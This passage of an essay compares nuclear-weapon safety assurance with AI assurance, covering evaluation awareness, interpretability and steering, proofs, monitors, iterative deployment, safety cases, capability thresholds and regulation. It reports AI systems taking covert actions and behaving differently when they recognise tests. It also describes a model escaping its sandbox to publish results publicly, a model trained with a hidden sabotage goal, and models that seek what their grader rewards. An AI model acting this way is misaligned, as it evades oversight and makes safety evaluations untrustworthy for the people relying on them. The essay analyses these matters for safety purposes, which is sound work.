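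The runs in which o3 mentioned a test can explain only a minority of the improvement. Even if all of them would otherwise have ended in a covert action, they would account for 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. The written reasoning can't be used to measure how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Mentions of tests also rose without honesty training, from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples in a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving abilities.

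Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure the ability directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary conversations and coding sessions. They showed these to 12 models, asked each model up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest.

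These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked directly, and a model at work may never raise the question. The scores also depend partly on which model wrote the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of the variation. All the judges found real sessions with Anthropic's Claude models more natural than those with other companies' models. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect.

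A model would not need a score near 1 to pass its tests if it misbehaved only when it rated a situation as almost certainly real. It would then behave well in most real use too, which would make the exceptions harder to find.

Disguising the superficial features of a test seems to work for small models. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), compact models rely mainly on the structure of a prompt, but models approaching 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation and remember more published tests. A tester can rewrite the format of a question in minutes, but making the situation convincing takes much more work, such as simulating a company with years of email and colleagues who reply sensibly.

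Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models write that they are being tested, doing so has little effect on how they act. But Apollo found a causal effect in o3. The results may differ because the studies used different models and situations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, supports that reading. It treats recognising a test and acting differently because of it as separate questions, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which they measure.

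A model may also do things it would otherwise avoid if it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no consequences. Anthropic's instructions suggested to the model that its surroundings were simulated in the security tests that reached real organisations.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, citing an Anthropic document from 2026, mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The decision was sound, since if a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 30,000 of three million clean trials count as evidence. They support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

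### Looking inside the network

Several research programmes aim to do for AI what physics does for weapons assurance. Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, to learn what it represents and how it reaches an answer. If they could find the parts responsible for dangerous behaviour, developers might be able to guard those parts as Sandia guards the path to the detonators.

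Evaluation awareness is a good test of the idea because researchers know roughly what to look for. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of activations, to tell whether a model was reading a test prompt or an ordinary one. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in each of the six models, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. So the distinction is present in the models' activations, whether or not they write about it.

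Researchers can also alter a model's activations, a technique called steering. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, combining steering with rewritten prompts changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that they readily recognised as tests. In an earlier experiment, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Steering made it behave during the test as it did with real users.

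This is already useful to testers, who could run the same evaluation with and without steering and compare the results. It is far from a safety component like the stronglink, which guards the only intended path to the detonators. The signal found in the experiments accompanies test recognition, but the model might also be able to recognise a test without it. The remaining 29% of prompts suggest that it sometimes can, although crude steering might explain some of them.

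Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, judge that interpretability does not provide what assurance needs. To meet their standard, researchers would have to show that a harmful behaviour cannot occur without the part of the model they have identified, and that this part keeps its role after further training. Stevens's challenge to sceptics at Sandia would be a fair test. Researchers would examine a model's activations, predict its behaviour on inputs a sceptic chose, and check how often they were right.

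A description of a network could also be accurate only for the inputs that researchers used to make it, just as Sandia's wiring diagrams were correct only until the circuit boards burned.

### Proof

Other researchers want mathematical guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least that the probability of violating it stays below some limit.

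A proof would avoid the counting problem because it can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Evaluation awareness wouldn't undermine it either, because a proof doesn't depend on watching the system behave.

The weak point of a proof is its description of the world. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real ones may differ from it. Mechanical engineers allow for such differences by making a part stronger than their calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can define what extra stress would mean for a program. A proof based on a warhead's wiring diagram would have been valid but useless in a fire, because fire can change the wiring.

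An AI agent's surroundings include people, other software and sometimes other agents. Developers might use machine learning to build a world model that covers all of these, but they would then face the original problem of assuring something trained. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model that a system learns, as a self-driving car does through its cameras. They regard the guaranteed-safety proposal as speculative.

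To make Dalrymple's approach work on a general-purpose agent, supporters would have to show that the world model contains the routes to serious harm, including ones nobody has listed. Sandia avoided having to list such routes by drawing a boundary around a few parts. The closest equivalent for AI is to prove something narrow, for example that a payment system never releases money without a valid signature. This proves much less than that the AI model is safe, but it needs a world model with only a few components, which engineers can inspect.

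### Simpler parts around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that kind of narrowing. They consider aligning opaque models "intractable" and want engineers to work on using AI safely and spend less effort on making the AI itself safe. In their scheme, designers treat the model as an untrusted component and surround it with other components that check its outputs while it runs.

How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI. A hypothetical model that orders stock for a hospital pharmacy would be an easy case. Its purpose is specific, so engineers can list the hazards, such as ordering too little insulin or a hundred times too much. A short conventional program can reject any order outside set limits, and engineers can examine all of that program. An agent that does whatever a person at a computer might do is harder, because a checker would have to judge whether a piece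 of code or an email serves the user's purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such checking will probably need more AI.

They want those AI checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, but that reliability is hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, they will fail together once in ten billion hours on average. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the programs were independent. A model and its monitor could also share a weakness, and the correlated errors that researchers have found in language models make that more likely.

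So this approach would have to show that every route to serious harm passes through a guard, and that at least one guard on each route is simple enough for people to analyse. Testing alone cannot show either. Developers can meet both conditions for some actions, such as payments or access to a production server. Nobody has explained how to meet them for the text that an agent writes to a person who trusts it.

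Bloomfield and Rushby go too far in urging engineers to stop trying to align models. Apollo's training made covert actions about 30 times rarer in tests of o3. The resulting rate of four in 1,000 is far short of the standard for nuclear weapons, and test recognition may account for some of the change, but even a partial improvement leaves fewer bad actions for the guards to catch. Their advice to guard models doesn't depend on their October 2025 opinion that the most extreme dangers of AI are remote, because an unreliable component needs guarding whether it threatens a company's data or something larger.

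### Cheap tests and quick corrections

AI developers have some advantages that Sandia's engineers lacked. They can run a model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and run it again, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could repeat the Goldsboro bomber crash with one wire in a different place. A developer that finds a fault can also replace, within days, every copy of the model that it runs itself, while Sandia waited many years for refits to reach warheads in the field.

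These advantages make fly-fix-fly more practical for small AI failures than it ever was for weapons, but they help less with rare disasters. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system as its developers corrected it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early in testing, which leaves the rare ones still to be found. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

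A correction may also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so Littlewood and Strigini considered the possible damage from a bad fix unlimited. The usual fix for a neural network is more training, which affects the same parameters that produce the rest of its behaviour. When Apollo's researchers gave o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That was still far below the original 8.7%, but the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

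Another problem is that training against misbehaviour can teach the model to hide the tendency instead of removing it, and a test gives the same clean result either way. Apollo's researchers tried to tell the two apart by giving o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor before applying the honesty training. The training largely suppressed the goal, though determined testers still found cases in which the model pursued it. The model had not tried to resist the training, so the experiment doesn't cover a model that would.

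In July 2026 Apollo Research described a newer study which found that the reinforcement learning used to build commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards. Their visible misbehaviour fell at the same time.

Developers who rely on quick correction would therefore need evidence from tests that they had never used for training and that the model could not distinguish from real work. They would have to keep making new tests, because once they train a model on a test, good results on it may show only that the model has learned that test.

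## What do AI developers use in place of an accident record?

OpenAI uses a version of fly-fix-fly that it calls iterative deployment. It gives a new model to a few users, watches for problems, corrects them and then widens access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) defends this method with a case from inside the company.

Some OpenAI employees had been using a model built to work on a single problem for very long periods, and it did things that the company's tests had not caught. In one exercise it was told to share results only on an internal messaging service, but it got out of its sandbox and published them on a public website for programmers. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action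 separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Weapon history supports this, because nobody had planned for a bomb going from extreme cold straight into a fire until it happened at Bunker Hill in 1964.

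The same case also shows the method's limits. Tests built from observed failures cover only what someone has already observed, which was Sandia's objection to designing for a list of known accidents. Correction also could not undo the leak, because although OpenAI quickly took the model's post down, other programmers had already copied the technique, and several later entries in the same competition cite it. That technique was harmless, but stolen private data would be just as hard to recall.

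Iterative deployment also depends on limited access, close monitoring and someone able to stop the model in time. OpenAI published its defence of the approach on 20 July, one day after an alert led it to begin shutting down the tests behind the Hugging Face attack. Those tests had not been closely monitored, and the break-in had ended six days before the alert.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

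Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers' methods will have to work the first time on an AI system strong enough to stop people from correcting it, because a failure would leave nobody able to fix it. They expect developers to build such a system eventually, and until then developers can learn only from weaker systems that people can still correct. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs afterwards.

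A supporter of gradual deployment can answer that nuclear engineers faced the same demand and met it partly by studying smaller failures. Parker Jones concluded from an accident in North Carolina, which caused no nuclear explosion, that a low-voltage switch was a poor last safeguard. On this view, if developers release models often and in small steps, each model should be a fair guide to the next, while a developer that waits for a complete theory misses failures that might have corrected it.

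Learning from precursors works best when the precursor and the possible disaster involve the same machine. After the Goldsboro accident, engineers could take apart the switch from the bomb itself. AI developers' precursors come from earlier, weaker models, and what those models visibly do wrong reveals little about a successor that can hide its misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, writing that failures its tests miss "may carry greater consequences" as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

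David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October that "the time for trial and error is over" and that AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation (The Business Times, *Time for trial and error is over*). The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that he wants redundant systems that stop a human error from turning into a disaster, and that he doesn't think new laws alone will be enough. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Aviation only partly supports Robinson's argument, because although regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, what they check for comes largely from decades of investigated crashes, and AI developers have no comparable record.

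OpenAI and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets criteria for the risks the company must prepare for in advance, and one of them is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI therefore already accepts that it must prevent some failures rather than learn from them. It disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares over how close such failures are and whether anyone would recognise the last safe step before taking it. This is a dispute about where to set the limit, and someone has to specify one before the accident, as Walske did for nuclear weapons in 1968. His letter specified an event, a probability and an exposure, and he was responsible for the stockpile as a whole.

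### Capability thresholds

The most common substitute for an accident record is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open entirely new routes, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition is reasonably clear, but the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not attach a probability to that phrase.

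A capability threshold describes how much damage a model could do, much as yield in megatons describes how much a bomb could do. It works like a rule that any weapon above a certain yield must have two stronglinks, and it doesn't set a limit on the chance of an accident.

Such a rule can still change what a company does. In August 2026, as its models neared the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. But OpenAI can also change the rule, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that month that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

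On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set capability level. For the first level, the test would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

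OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. For *N* words, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of their probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

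Perplexity is the closest anyone in AI has come to a unit like pounds of TNT, but it is less consistent, because the score depends on the text the tester chooses and on how the model divides that text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare. He also accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code.

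In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out that physics allowed the International Atomic Energy Agency to define "significant quantities" of uranium and plutonium largely in advance. He thinks it is much harder to define an equivalent amount of computing power for AI, because data, training methods and a system's design also matter.

### Safety cases

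A capability threshold triggers a demand for safeguards, and a safety case is one way to argue that the safeguards are good enough. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted it to advanced AI. A developer following their method works through six steps:

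1. Describe the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and the setting in which it will run.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify the assumptions about that setting, for example that the operators will follow the rules.
4. Break the system down into subsystems.
5. Argue that no subsystem will cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Argue that the subsystems will not cause one by interacting.

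Goldsboro's four safeguards would have passed the fifth step and failed the sixth.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make for a system's safety into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to defend, and like the separate capsule in early bombs, it is convincing without any estimate of how a safeguard will behave. But the argument stops working as models improve, and OpenAI could hardly use it for hacking once its models approached the Critical level. Trustworthiness then has to rest on trained behaviour, and the fourth kind of argument relies on AI models to judge other AI models that can share their errors.

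The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, adopted a definition of a safety case close to the one used in other industries. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) introduces a report, written with the institute's researchers, on models that hide their abilities and aims. Anthropic used the institute's definition to sketch several cases of its own, without the detailed measurements that a full case would need. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but that a case should ideally end in an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

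In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

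The accompanying rules, as described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, are more concrete. A colleague outside the team making the case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

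By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It said these judgements "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. That wording does not require a review, and weapon designers could not have put a bomb into service on those terms.

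The dissenting report is a good idea and is comparable to the minority opinions that weapon reviewers could file, but those usually came from the member who worked for a different government department. At OpenAI, the dissenter, the team and the people with the veto all work for the company that wants to train the model.

### Is there a number?

Clymer and colleagues let developers choose whether to assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine these into an overall estimate. A safety case that does this resembles a fault tree and, like one, depends on guesses.

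Other researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment more directly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors trace the pathways from a system's abilities to harm, place each one in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like one in ten billion, but somebody still has to decide which band is unacceptable.

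Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung address that decision in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold limits what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how much harm it may be expected to cause. Their example of a risk threshold is that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left blank. They think risk thresholds are better founded but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to use them to set capability thresholds and to base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately choose the numbers. This advice is sensible as things stand, and it is close to the position Sandia's safety department took around 1970, when it kept the logic of fault trees and dropped the probabilities.

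Put next to Walske's letter, the AI documents have most trouble with the second column:

| | Event | Highest permitted probability | Exposure | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walske's limit for accidents | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a million | One weapon in one accident | A Defense Department official |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | One model, before release or during development | OpenAI |
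| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Whatever the case covers | None | One training run | OpenAI's senior leaders |
| Clymer and colleagues' method | Outcomes the developer lists | Optional | One system in one setting | Developer |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Loss of human control | None | Each crossing of a capability level | Left open |

The exposure column would matter even if somebody filled in the probabilities. If twelve companies each released four models a year for ten years, and each kept its promise that no model had more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe could still be as high as 5%. A limit of one in a million would lower that maximum to about one in 2,000. Walske faced the same problem when the old wording implied a national risk of one in 100, but he could rewrite the standard for every weapon at once. No AI company's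 framework covers, or could cover, the combined risk from all the companies' models.

### Who checks the checkers?

The US government was the only customer for weapon surety and owned the laboratories' work. On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together over 60 people from AI, government and nuclear policy to ask what AI could learn from that history. Participants found the comparison "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them, while private companies lead AI research for commercial reasons. Several participants thought the Manhattan Project was a misleading model because the US government can't manage AI through secrecy or direct control.

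They doubted that anyone could copy the nuclear non-proliferation regime and preferred to start with smaller agreements, shared terms, incident reporting and regular meetings of experts. They also described a translation problem, in which policymakers don't know the models well enough to write precise rules and developers don't know how nuclear operations work. Panda's essay drew two lessons relevant to accidents from the nuclear record. The first was to vet the people who run powerful systems, as the military does for nuclear duties. The second was that technical alignment would not be enough, because the most dangerous nuclear moments came from misperception, bad incentives and failing organisations as well as from the weapons.

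AI companies look weakest on incentives. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI said it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The employees were writing to the people who wanted the release, whereas Glenn Fowler's 1974 letter, which also met resistance, went to a separate government agency, and Sandia could later raise the matter with the president and Congress.

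Another dispute followed in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In a post on X, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. They warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which is a reason to want assessors whose jobs don't depend on the company.

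In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman backed the idea. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) noted in late September that there was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation. An evaluator might therefore work inside a company with no agreed test to apply, and might also lack the power to stop a run. Plummer and Greenwood's separate review group at Sandia at least had its own funding and management, and a list of safety principles to compare designs with.

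The companies have reasons to cooperate, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI presents shared standards as a way to take precautions without a competitive penalty. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. He thinks that OpenAI's rules for training, if fully implemented, would be far better than current practice but might still not be enough.

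President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI has asked for something firmer. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until it does. Two weeks later the company proposed international technical standards, but said it did not intend them as a licensing system or mandatory approval before release. The proposal therefore leaves out the step that weapon safety relied on most, which was approval before use. No nuclear weapon system could enter service until the Secretary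 of Defense had approved its safety rules.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who disclose catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, but the law sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, and each company writes its own framework. The largest fine is a million dollars per violation.

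The European Union's powers go furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, require changes or withdrawal from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Like California, the EU does not set a numerical limit on risk, and it acts mainly on models that reach the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, covers models it has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
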